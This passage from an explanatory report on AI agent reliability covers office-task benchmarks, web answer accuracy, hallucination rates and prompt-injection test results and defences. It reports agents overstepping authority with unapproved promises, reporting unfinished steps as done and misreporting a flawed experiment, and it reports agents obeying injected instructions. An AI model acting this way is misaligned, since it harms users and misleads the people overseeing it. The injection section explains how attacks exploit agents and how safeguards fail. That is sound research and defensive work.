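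| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 16.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% | 10.4% |

Failures here also tend to recur on the same tasks, but more for some models than for others. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score within three points of each other on a single run. Across repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on 21% of tasks, compared with 47% for Opus 5.5, so a user could predict GPT-6 Astra's failures far better from experience.

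These percentages don't estimate how many ordinary office days an agent would get right. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed at least once, which lowers the scores. The judge was slightly lenient, which raises them. On 150 runs that two people reviewed together, it passed eight that they failed and failed none that they passed.

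Devin, a commercial software agent from Cognition, did no better on the same tasks. It used Claude Opus 5.5 inside its own harness, and passed 35.0% of individual runs and 11.1% of tasks on every run.

### Promising what someone else must approve

On average across the 11 models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks. They passed 61.3% of the organisational checks on discretion and fairness, which involve keeping confidences, raising a colleague's mistake privately and not prejudging people. They passed 76.3% of the other organisational checks. When the strongest agents failed a task with both technical and organisational checks, they had passed every technical check in 79% of those runs.

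In one task the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show along with an advertiser's airtime. On one of its three workdays, GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings, passed on the new schedule and kept the newsroom informed. It also offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed, although the advertiser's contract, which was in the agent's files, showed that the offer needed his approval. The advertiser answered as if the slot were available. The agent passed 11 of the 12 checks that day. It made an unapproved offer on a second workday too. On one of those two days it tried to withdraw the offer, but the email had already been sent. It passed every check on the remaining workday.

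Overstepping of this kind accounts for about a third of the failed checks that the researchers classified. Agents made 243 promises that someone else had to approve and reported 133 steps as done before they were. The traveller's assistant would make the second mistake if it told Priya the new arrival time while the ticket still needed one more click. About half of the failed checks involved unfinished work, often because the agent waited past a deadline or left for the day too early. The rest were leaks, often through refusals whose wording hinted at the secret.

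More reasoning only slightly reduced overstepping. Across nine models run at two effort levels, higher effort cut failures to take required actions by 30%, but cut failures to avoid prohibited ones by only 10%.

General capability was even worse at predicting whether a model could keep a secret. Across 15 models, performance on all other checks had a correlation of 0.87 with Epoch AI's index of general capability. For keeping confidences, the correlation was 0.30, too low to distinguish from chance with so few models. This result is based on 36 checks, the ones on which human reviewers and the judge agreed least. It also weakens when Barres and colleagues leave out the models they used to select the tasks and those models' successors. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that the pattern on WorkBench, where stronger models also did less damage, extends to every kind of damage.

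Barres and colleagues tested whether a second model could catch an agent's mistakes. They showed five models the records of 446 runs, without the list of checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. They read the two bad days at the television station 30 times and approved every time. In 19 of those readings, they described the unapproved offer and endorsed it. Claude Fable 5.2 reasoned that "the slot is hers to schedule".

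By contrast, when the judge model had the checks, it matched the reviewers' agreed verdict on 97.8% of rulings. The models could recognise a breach once somebody had written down the rule. A user might get more out of a reviewing model, and perhaps out of the assistant itself, by listing what the assistant may not promise, decide or share.

An approval step on outgoing messages should also work better here than it does for train tickets. The person approving the email to the advertiser can see the whole offer and can stop it if she knows that the sales manager hasn't agreed, though she has to read every message with that in mind.

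### How professionals did in the same seat

People would also fail some of these simulated workdays. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals take the agent's place, some with an AI assistant. The researchers could grade people and agents by the same checks on 27 tasks.

| Checks passed | Professionals | Average agent | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organisational, without discretion | 53% | 74% | 95% |
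| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The average agent scored well above the professionals on everything except discretion, where its one-point lead could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from 11 points behind to 15 ahead). When Barres and colleagues sorted the checks into six narrower groups, the average agent had no clear lead on honesty or on judgment under risk either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than the professionals in all six.

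The conditions favoured the agents, which beat hurried newcomers rather than experienced staff. The professionals were new to the company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time. Each agent turn counted as 30 seconds, however much the agent read. The professionals explained 286 of the checks they had missed, and said they would, or probably would, have met 204 of those in their own jobs.

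That is still relevant to the complaint that assistants make mistakes, because people also delegate to hurried newcomers. But the alternative to an assistant acting for the traveller is someone who knows Priya, the meeting and what can be said about it.

People can fall much further behind AI when a job has no organisational side. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports another Mercor study, of 12 junior accountants working on simplified, well-defined accounting tasks. They scored 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes.

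### What a simulated office leaves out

In a simulated office, researchers can follow a mistake to its consequences without harming anyone, because the advertiser doesn't exist. They can also restart the same morning for each run. ClawBench used live sites, so Zhang and colleagues had to block the final message and couldn't see how anyone would have reacted.

The simulated colleagues are a weak point, since they may be more patient or helpful than real ones. Barres et al. had three different language models play the colleagues on 30 tasks and detected no significant change in any agent's pass rate. However, all three models could share the same unrealistic habits.

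Almost none of this work takes place on live websites. ShellBench includes web pages only as saved files, and CoworkerBench's agents use tools instead of a graphical interface. Neither test includes login pages, pop-ups or defences against bots, which stopped so many runs in ClawBench. For the train errand, these tests provide some evidence of how well an assistant would handle the email to Priya, but little of how well it would buy the ticket. A product has to do both, so it can fail through weaknesses on the web as well as lapses of judgment.

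### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on its own work rather than with simulated colleagues. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

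In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used the standard that Epoch AI applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that the organisation could safely hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, which is a partial score, not the share of tasks completed. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted the same work.

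One error came from GPT-6 Astra, which ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only its report would have had no reason to suspect the set-up. Hong and colleagues' other example is an obvious failure, a chart by Fable 5.1 with far too much information in it.

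No model reached the standard in Hong's November round either, although the round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

Epoch AI is a small research group with exacting habits, and 11 tasks is a small sample. The group also removes tasks from the test once models can do them, so by design the remaining tasks are ones models still fail. One task it removed was drawing a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. That is reliable enough for charts because a reader who gets a bad one loses only a few seconds and has to ask again.

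## Answers drawn from the web: accuracy and sources

Looking up facts is the most common use of an assistant that can reach the web. A wrong fact is usually harder to spot than a bad chart because, in a well-written answer, it looks the same as a right one. The user does at least have a chance to catch the mistake before acting on it.

Suppose the traveller asks the assistant only whether she can change her ticket on the day of travel and what that would cost, because she isn't ready to let it handle the ticket for her.

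### From a question to a cited answer

An assistant answers such a question in roughly five steps, and each can introduce an error of its own.

1. It turns the request into search terms. If it drops "on the day of travel", the results may cover only changes made in advance.
2. It chooses pages from the results. It may pick a travel blog over the train company's own conditions.
3. It reads the pages. The company's page may be last year's, or the fee may be in a table that the harness garbled when it converted the page to text.
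4. It combines what it has read. It may join the fee for one kind of ticket to the deadline for another, or invent a detail, such as a 15-minute grace period that appears on no page.
5. It attaches links. A link may lead to a page that doesn't mention the fee.

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others by opening the link. If the traveller opens it and finds no grace period, she has caught the assistant inventing one. But if the assistant correctly read an outdated page, the link will support the wrong answer word for word. An assistant can also attach the wrong link to a true claim. Whether an answer is correct and whether its sources support it are therefore separate questions, and most tests check only one.

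### BrowseComp and hard-to-find facts

Wei and colleagues published BrowseComp in 2025 to test whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science and history. People wrote them so that the answers would be hard to find but short and easy to verify. A question might describe a short-lived television series by a few facts about its plot and cast, and ask for a name. Wei and colleagues also confirmed that the models of the time, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, couldn't solve the questions.

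Agents now solve about nine in ten of the test's 1,266 questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists September 2026 scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. The margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, so the top three are practically level. Teams of agents can do better than one, as in June, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% with several agents working together, according to R&D World. There appear to be no published scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

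Developers ran most of these tests on their own models, but one outside result is close to theirs. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, tested four models with different search services and different limits on the number of searches. Its best result in August was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching.

A score of 91% on BrowseComp doesn't mean that 91% of everyday answers are correct. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 256k* describes the benchmark's answers as obscure, unchanging over time and well supported by evidence on the web. Few of those conditions hold for a ticket fee, which may have changed last month or may differ between two pages of the same website. An agent can also check its answer to a BrowseComp question, such as the name of a television series, against all the clues in the question, whereas the traveller's question contains no clues that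 would expose a wrong fee.

The scoring also covers only the final answer. An agent can name the right series and still describe it inaccurately or link to the wrong page. Agents in *ShellBench*'s restaurant task likewise often chose correctly without naming all their sources.

Effort is another difference. Steel.dev notes that Opus 5 reached 90.8% at its maximum effort setting, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That budget probably applied to each question, in which case a question that used all of it would cost at least $50 at list price, before any discount for text the model had already read. An assistant that replies to a casual question within seconds does far less work.

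On the other hand, answers to most everyday questions are much easier to find than answers to BrowseComp's, so ordinary accuracy could be higher or lower than 91%. Someone has to check ordinary answers to find out.

### Journalists check answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and other members on the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about news and current affairs. In June and July 2025 they judged more than 3,000 answers. A toolkit from the EBU and BBC describes a significant issue as one that "could materially mislead the user".

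| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| Major accuracy issue | 20% |

The 81% comes from an article by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and the 20% from The Sofia Globe's *Study*, a news report on the results. Accuracy issues included invented details and outdated information. Sourcing issues included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions.

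Headlines about the study used the 45% figure, which readers can easily mistake for the share of answers that were wrong. Since 20% of answers had a major accuracy issue, at least 25% had a significant issue of another kind. These could include answers with correct facts but no attribution. The 20% figure is more relevant to a reader who only wants to know what happened.

Gemini also raised the averages. It had significant issues of any kind in 76% of its answers, and the EBU and BBC report significant sourcing issues in 72%. The other three assistants were all below 25% for sourcing. If each assistant gave about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35% for significant issues of any kind and about 17% for sourcing.

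The broadcasters know their own coverage well, so they are good judges of whether an answer misrepresents it. They also have a stake in the result, because assistants compete with them for audiences, and the EBU (2025) and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. Leaving a broadcaster's name out of an answer is a serious error to the broadcaster but may matter little to a reader.

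News is probably harder than many other subjects because facts change within hours and early reports are often wrong, so the results don't directly apply to questions about recipes or ticket rules.

The answers are also about a year and a half old, and assistants were improving quickly even then. In the BBC's earlier study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues, compared with 37% in the larger study. Developers have replaced the models behind all four assistants since the summer of 2025, so the larger study is better evidence of the kinds of error to expect than of how common they are now.

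### Whether the link supports the sentence

Sourcing problems were the most common cause of significant issues in the news study. The EBU and BBC were particularly concerned about answers that attributed a false claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. Such an error does more harm than an unsourced mistake because readers who trust the broadcaster have a reason to believe the claim without checking it.

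The journalists' 31% is the share of answers with sourcing problems, so the error rate for individual claims depends on how many sourced claims each answer makes. If an answer makes eight, each with a 95% chance of being properly sourced, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is badly sourced is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The 31% is therefore compatible with about 95% of claims being properly sourced. If a typical answer made only two such claims, the same 31% would mean that about one claim in six was badly sourced. Errors may also cluster in a few answers, which would change the estimate.

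A direct test of citations has to go through an answer claim by claim, and it needs two measures:

- the share of claims that have at least one supporting source;
- the share of links that support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and attaches one link to each of eight, and six of those links support their claims. It scores 60% on the first measure, the share of claims supported by a link, and 75% on the second, the share of links that support their claims. An assistant could raise the second score by linking only its safest claims, but more of its claims would then have no source for the reader to check.

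Neither measure covers the quality of the source. An assistant that copied every sentence from an outdated page and linked to it each time would score 100% on both.

### Guessing when the answer is missing

When a search finds nothing useful or a site blocks the agent, the assistant can either report that it found no answer or guess from memory, as an early version of Han's WebFovea did.

BrowseComp counts only correct answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argued that this kind of grading gives models and their developers a reason to attempt every question. Its own test, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 factual questions, which each model attempts once without search or any other tools. The results therefore show how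 models respond from memory alone.

The firm's main measure of guessing is what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or a little under 5% of all questions.

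For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm published the hallucination rate (50%) and an overall score of 48. The scores of the two Gemini 4 models match the percentage they got right minus the percentage they got wrong. If the same is true of Opus 5.5, and it got a share a of the questions right, then

a − 0.5 × (1 − a) = 0.48

which gives an a of about 65%, with about 17% of all questions answered wrongly. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% and ranks it second in accuracy, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. It must then have got at least as many right as Opus 5.5, which puts a limit on its wrong answers.

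| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Right, when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 65% or more | about 20% or less | 76% or more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 96% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, and the Gemini models at high effort, the highest setting Google offered for Argon.

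The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. By that measure the Gemini models are well ahead, although their knowledge is more limited. The tradeoff is that Argon left about half of the questions unanswered. That is often acceptable for a person with a search engine, because she knows to look elsewhere when she gets no answer, whereas a wrong answer could mislead her. It could also help the assistant, because recognising a gap in its knowledge can prompt a search.

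These percentages apply only to hard questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. Argon's measured hallucination rate fell from 15% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved, from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions may explain part of the difference. A correct answer counts as an error if the answer key is wrong, and when a model seldom guesses, a few such cases make up a large share of its errors.

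A model's ability to search is largely separate from its tendency to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored about one point apart on BrowseComp, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience. Newer models don't always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 59%, nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra's on the same version of the test.

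The brand is also a poor guide. Gemini did worst in the 2025 news study, but Gemini 4 models did best on AA-Omniscience a year later. The two results concern different models and different faults. A model that seldom guesses from memory could still attach bad links to its answers, and AA-Omniscience doesn't measure that because it has no links.

### What the user can check

The traveller can verify the fee in under a minute if the link goes to the train company's conditions and the page has a date. Finding that page herself would have taken longer, so the assistant has saved her time even if it is sometimes wrong. BrowseComp's questions are likewise designed to have answers that take a long time to find but little time to confirm.

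Other answers take almost as much work to check as to produce. If the assistant reports that no cheaper train arrives before one o'clock, no single link can prove it, and she has to go through the timetable herself. The same goes for a claim that a hotel is the best in its price range. To check a news summary with eight claims, she may have to open eight pages, and she could have read a good article on the subject in that time.

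Asking the assistant how sure it is won't reliably tell her which answers need checking, given what Rabanser and colleagues found about stated confidence. It is more useful to ask for the exact wording that supports each important claim. She can search the linked page for those words in a few seconds, and if they aren't there, she shouldn't rely on the claim. This check catches fabrications and bad links, but not outdated pages.

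All of this depends on someone being able to check the answer before the assistant acts on it. When the assistant handles the whole task, it looks up the fee and then changes the ticket. If it has misread the conditions and nobody checks its answer first, the traveller finds out when she sees the charge on her card statement.

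## Pages that try to mislead the agent

A prompt injection is text written to make an agent act against its user, unlike an outdated page, which misleads by accident. Prompt injections can appear in a web page, an email, a shared file or an image. Most tests of ordinary reliability leave them out, although ShellBench's cluttered folders contain a few phishing emails.

### Commands and content in one stream

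When the traveller asks her assistant to move her to a later train, the harness combines her request, the developer's instructions and the text of the train company's page into one sequence for the model. *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Willison as saying that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". The harness can label each part, and developers train models to obey the user over the page, but this training doesn't guarantee that the model will always respect the labels.

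The agent has to judge which instructions on a page serve the traveller's request. It can't ignore all of them, because many are legitimate, such as those to enter a booking reference or choose a seat before continuing. An agent that ignored these couldn't change a ticket.

Browser agents have to make this judgment constantly. Anthropic points out that any page, advertisement or embedded document could carry an attack, and that an attacker could exploit any of the many actions the agent can take.

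An average failure rate understates the risk from attackers, because they look for weak spots. If an agent misreads one timetable in 200, the error could fall on any of them and will usually have minor results. But an attacker can try many versions of a text, discard those that fail and target as many people as possible with the one that works.

### Three conditions for serious harm

A misled agent can do only what its access allows. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

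- access to private data, such as a mailbox;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to send information out, such as by email.

The train errand meets all three conditions. The assistant searches the traveller's mail for Priya's address, reads pages and messages that other people wrote, and can send email. The traveller can limit the damage by removing any one of these conditions.

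| Removed | How the traveller could do it | What an attacker could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent looks up trains in a browser with no saved logins | A wrong answer, but no theft |
| Untrusted content | The agent works only on notes she wrote herself | Very little, because no hostile text reaches the agent |
| A way out | The agent reads her mail and drafts a reply, but can't send anything or open web pages | A bad draft, which she can read before sending |

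An agent that can't browse the web but can read the user's inbox is still exposed to untrusted content, because anyone who knows the user's address can send an email. If the agent can also send mail, it meets all three conditions without opening a web page.

Phoenix says in *The Lethal Trifecta* that any two of the conditions are survivable. That is a fair description of data theft, but not of every kind of harm. An agent with a payment card can buy the wrong thing without reading anything private, so untrusted text and the power to act are enough to cause harm. For an assistant that shops, the third condition, sending data out, should be widened to include any consequential action.

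### How a low rate grows

Small chances of success add up over repeated attacks, just as small errors add up over a long task. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 500. To keep the chance over 100 attempts below 1%, the agent could fall for no more than about one attempt in 10,000.

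An attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. If every owner's agent read it and the attack worked 0.5% of the time, about five people would be victims, and the attacker wouldn't need to know anything about them.

Real attempts aren't independent, however, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Anthropic's results show how much this matters.

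### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has detailed results on prompt injection. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran before release. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so these results are for the previous version.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attacks, no added safeguards | Successful attacks, with added safeguards |
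|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110 scenarios) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Virtual desktop | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Programming | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Programming, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |

The percentages are shares of all attempts, and the brackets show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack. The rows aren't comparable because the attackers and the safeguards differed.

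The browser test is the most relevant to the train errand. Anthropic ran it in Claude Cowork and made sure the agent always encountered the attack. A program checked whether it had worked. The attacks had first succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them without adapting them to Fable 5.1. Cowork always has some protection against injection, so the row without safeguards doesn't describe the product on sale.

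Without the safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded, all in ten scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 26 scenarios would have had a success. In the ten scenarios, 29% of attempts succeeded. An attacker who can find such a scenario will use it again, so 29% is a better guide to the danger than 2.64%.

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none of the 1,100 attempts across 110 scenarios worked. That is an excellent result, but it doesn't prove that the attacks' success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all such attacks, up to about 2.7% of scenarios could still be vulnerable at the 95% confidence level. An attacker who could adapt to the new model might do better. Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

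In the other tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a security firm, had practised on the same scenarios. With the stronger version in the programming test, safeguards cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters but protected only two more scenarios out of 40. The safeguards would help much more against an attacker with one attempt than against one with 200. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a model of real attacks.

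### When a safeguard brings in a weaker model

Many of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 actually succeeded against an older model. Anthropic screens requests for content related to hacking and biological weapons, and the older model can answer flagged requests in place of Fable 5.1.

In the browser test, an older model took over in about 16% of attempts, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 handled about 121 attempts, of which 20, or roughly one in six, succeeded. Where no older model was used, the rate was below 1%. The comparison isn't exact because the filters may have flagged the more dangerous scenarios, but the programming tests are consistent with this difference. With the stronger attacker and no added safeguards, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

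A filter against one kind of misuse can therefore weaken protection against another. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. The name of the model a user selected is an imperfect guide to how well her agent will resist an attack.

More capable models can be less resistant to misleading pages. In the browser test without added safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.28%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 5 and 6.04% for Fable 5.

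### Gray Swan's shared benchmark

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to attack leading models. With the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers, it turned the results into a benchmark of attacks that tend to work on many models. The attacks try to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise computers or move money. Anthropic reports these rates for models without special protection against injection:

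| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it worked by clicking on a screen, where the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%. The rate was 0.3% in programming, and no attack succeeded when the model used tools directly. The traveller's assistant has to click through a website, so the average of 1.0% probably understates its risk.

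Opus 5 looked safer at its launch, when The Decoder, a technology news site, reported its rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%, less than half the later figure. Between the two figures, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Other changes in the test conditions may explain some of the increase, but a published rate can evidently go out of date even when the model stays the same.

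Anthropic's document gives a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which predates the Gemini 4 generation. Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5% after 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives no rate for Astra with safeguards off. The two companies' figures don't provide a fair ranking because OpenAI's set of 1,810 attacks differs slightly from Anthropic's 1,804, and the safeguards differ too. OpenAI's figures still matter to users of its dots, which run on Astra.

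OpenAI also built a test in which an agent on a browsing task could find a message board containing instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the harmful instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate isn't an estimate of how often it misbehaved in ordinary use.

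### Better scores and a new weakness in Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test the company reports. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. That should limit the harm when an attack works.

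But Anthropic also admits in the system card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions, presumably in a situation that those injection tests don't cover, perhaps when users paste text into their messages. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the model's treatment of pasted text among the behaviours that differ from Opus 5 and need handling. If the traveller pastes a stranger's email into her request, the email becomes part of her own message, so the model has less reason to distrust it.

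### Four kinds of defence

Developers can train a model to resist hostile text. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, which automatically generates attacks for use in training. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. OpenAI uses GPT-Red for both training and testing, which makes Gray Swan's outside result more informative.

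Separate programs can also check the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's "auto mode", the safeguard behind the 0% in the browser test, combines two of these. One checks pages and files for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on them, and the other checks the model's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. If each program missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. That figure could be as high as 10% if the same disguise worked against both.

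Separating permissions works even when nobody recognises the attack. The traveller could let one agent change the ticket with access only to the train company's site, then ask another to write to Priya without opening any web pages. A hostile page could still spoil the booking, but it couldn't reach her mail. This is less convenient, because she has to pass the arrival time from one agent to the other. Microsoft applies a related idea within the prompt, using a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

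Approval steps are another defence. OpenAI used simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to test its policy on when agents must ask for approval. The tests covered some of the same harms as injection tests but didn't test injection itself.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
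|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions. It had less effect on Astra, which already made fewer, and it didn't reduce Astra's disclosures of private information. A payment is an obvious point for an agent to stop and ask, but an agent can disclose private information in a message that looks routine.

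The policy was also a set of instructions to the model. An attack that misleads the model about what the user wants might also convince it that it doesn't need approval. A rule that the harness enforces, such as a fingerprint check before every payment, doesn't depend on the model's judgment in that way.

### Whether anyone can solve it completely

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model itself, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions, according to the website SuperAlign. In December 2025, OpenAI similarly warned that such attacks were unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), and admitted that a full solution may never come, according to The Decoder.

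Models have improved a great deal since then. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a virtual desktop without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. Seven months later, two of 2,800 attempts worked on Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's desktop test. The tests may differ, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large drop. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny as calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

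Cherny and the security agency can both be right, because he was describing how often attacks work and the agency was describing the lack of a guarantee against them. A bank can accept a small, stable rate of card fraud because it can measure the losses and refund customers. The rate of successful attacks on an agent is less stable, since one new technique can raise it overnight, and a refund can't reverse harm such as a leaked email.

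### How often ordinary users meet an attack

Defenders of agents can reply that all these tests begin with an attack already in front of the agent, while most people's agents may rarely see one. Anthropic makes part of this argument when it says that the attackers in its adaptive tests practise on the exact scenarios and get many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and becomes more likely to be caught with each attempt.

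The strength of the reply depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an agent opens 50 pages a day, and each attack it meets has a 2.64% chance of success, as in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards. If one page in 100,000 carried an attack, the user's risk of a successful attack over a year would be about 0.5%. If one page in 1,000 did, it would be about 39%. There appears to be no reliable public count to show which rate is closer to the truth. Safeguards would reduce both risks.

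The indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI's own testing uncovered the class of attacks that prompted its December 2025 security update, which is compatible with few real victims. SuperAlign maintains that real incidents show injection isn't a rare curiosity, but incidents alone aren't enough to calculate a rate. Victims may also be undercounted, because a stolen email stays in the mailbox, so its owner may never learn that an agent sent a copy elsewhere.

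Misleading pages have been rare, but that is also a weak basis for predicting next year's risk. Few criminals had reason to write pages to mislead agents that could only summarise them, but an agent that can pay and send email is a more valuable target.

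## What happens in real use: user studies, hands-on trials and incidents

Researchers chose the tasks in nearly all the tests so far, whereas users choose their own, word them as they like and stop delegating what the agent keeps getting wrong. Evidence from real use is closer to the traveller's situation, but there is much less of it, and hardly anyone has collected it systematically.

### Eight blind users over three weeks

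Blind people may have more to gain from agents than most users. A screen reader speaks the contents of a screen one item at a time, while most software is designed for people who can see the layout and point at things. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave an agent to eight blind people aged 24 to 68, who used it on their own Windows computers for three weeks.

The researchers built a harness called OLLA, which takes commands in ordinary language and gives spoken feedback after every action. GPT-5, from August 2025, chose each action using a screenshot and a list of the controls on the screen. Participants used OLLA in 12 desktop programs, including Word, Excel, Outlook and Zoom. The study excluded web applications, so it shows how people use an agent but not how well agents work on the open web.

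Participants issued 1,258 commands. Four annotators did each task themselves to find the necessary steps, then graded the recordings.

| Outcome | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 661 | 52.5% |
| Partly completed | 431 | 34.3% |
| Failed | 166 | 13.2% |

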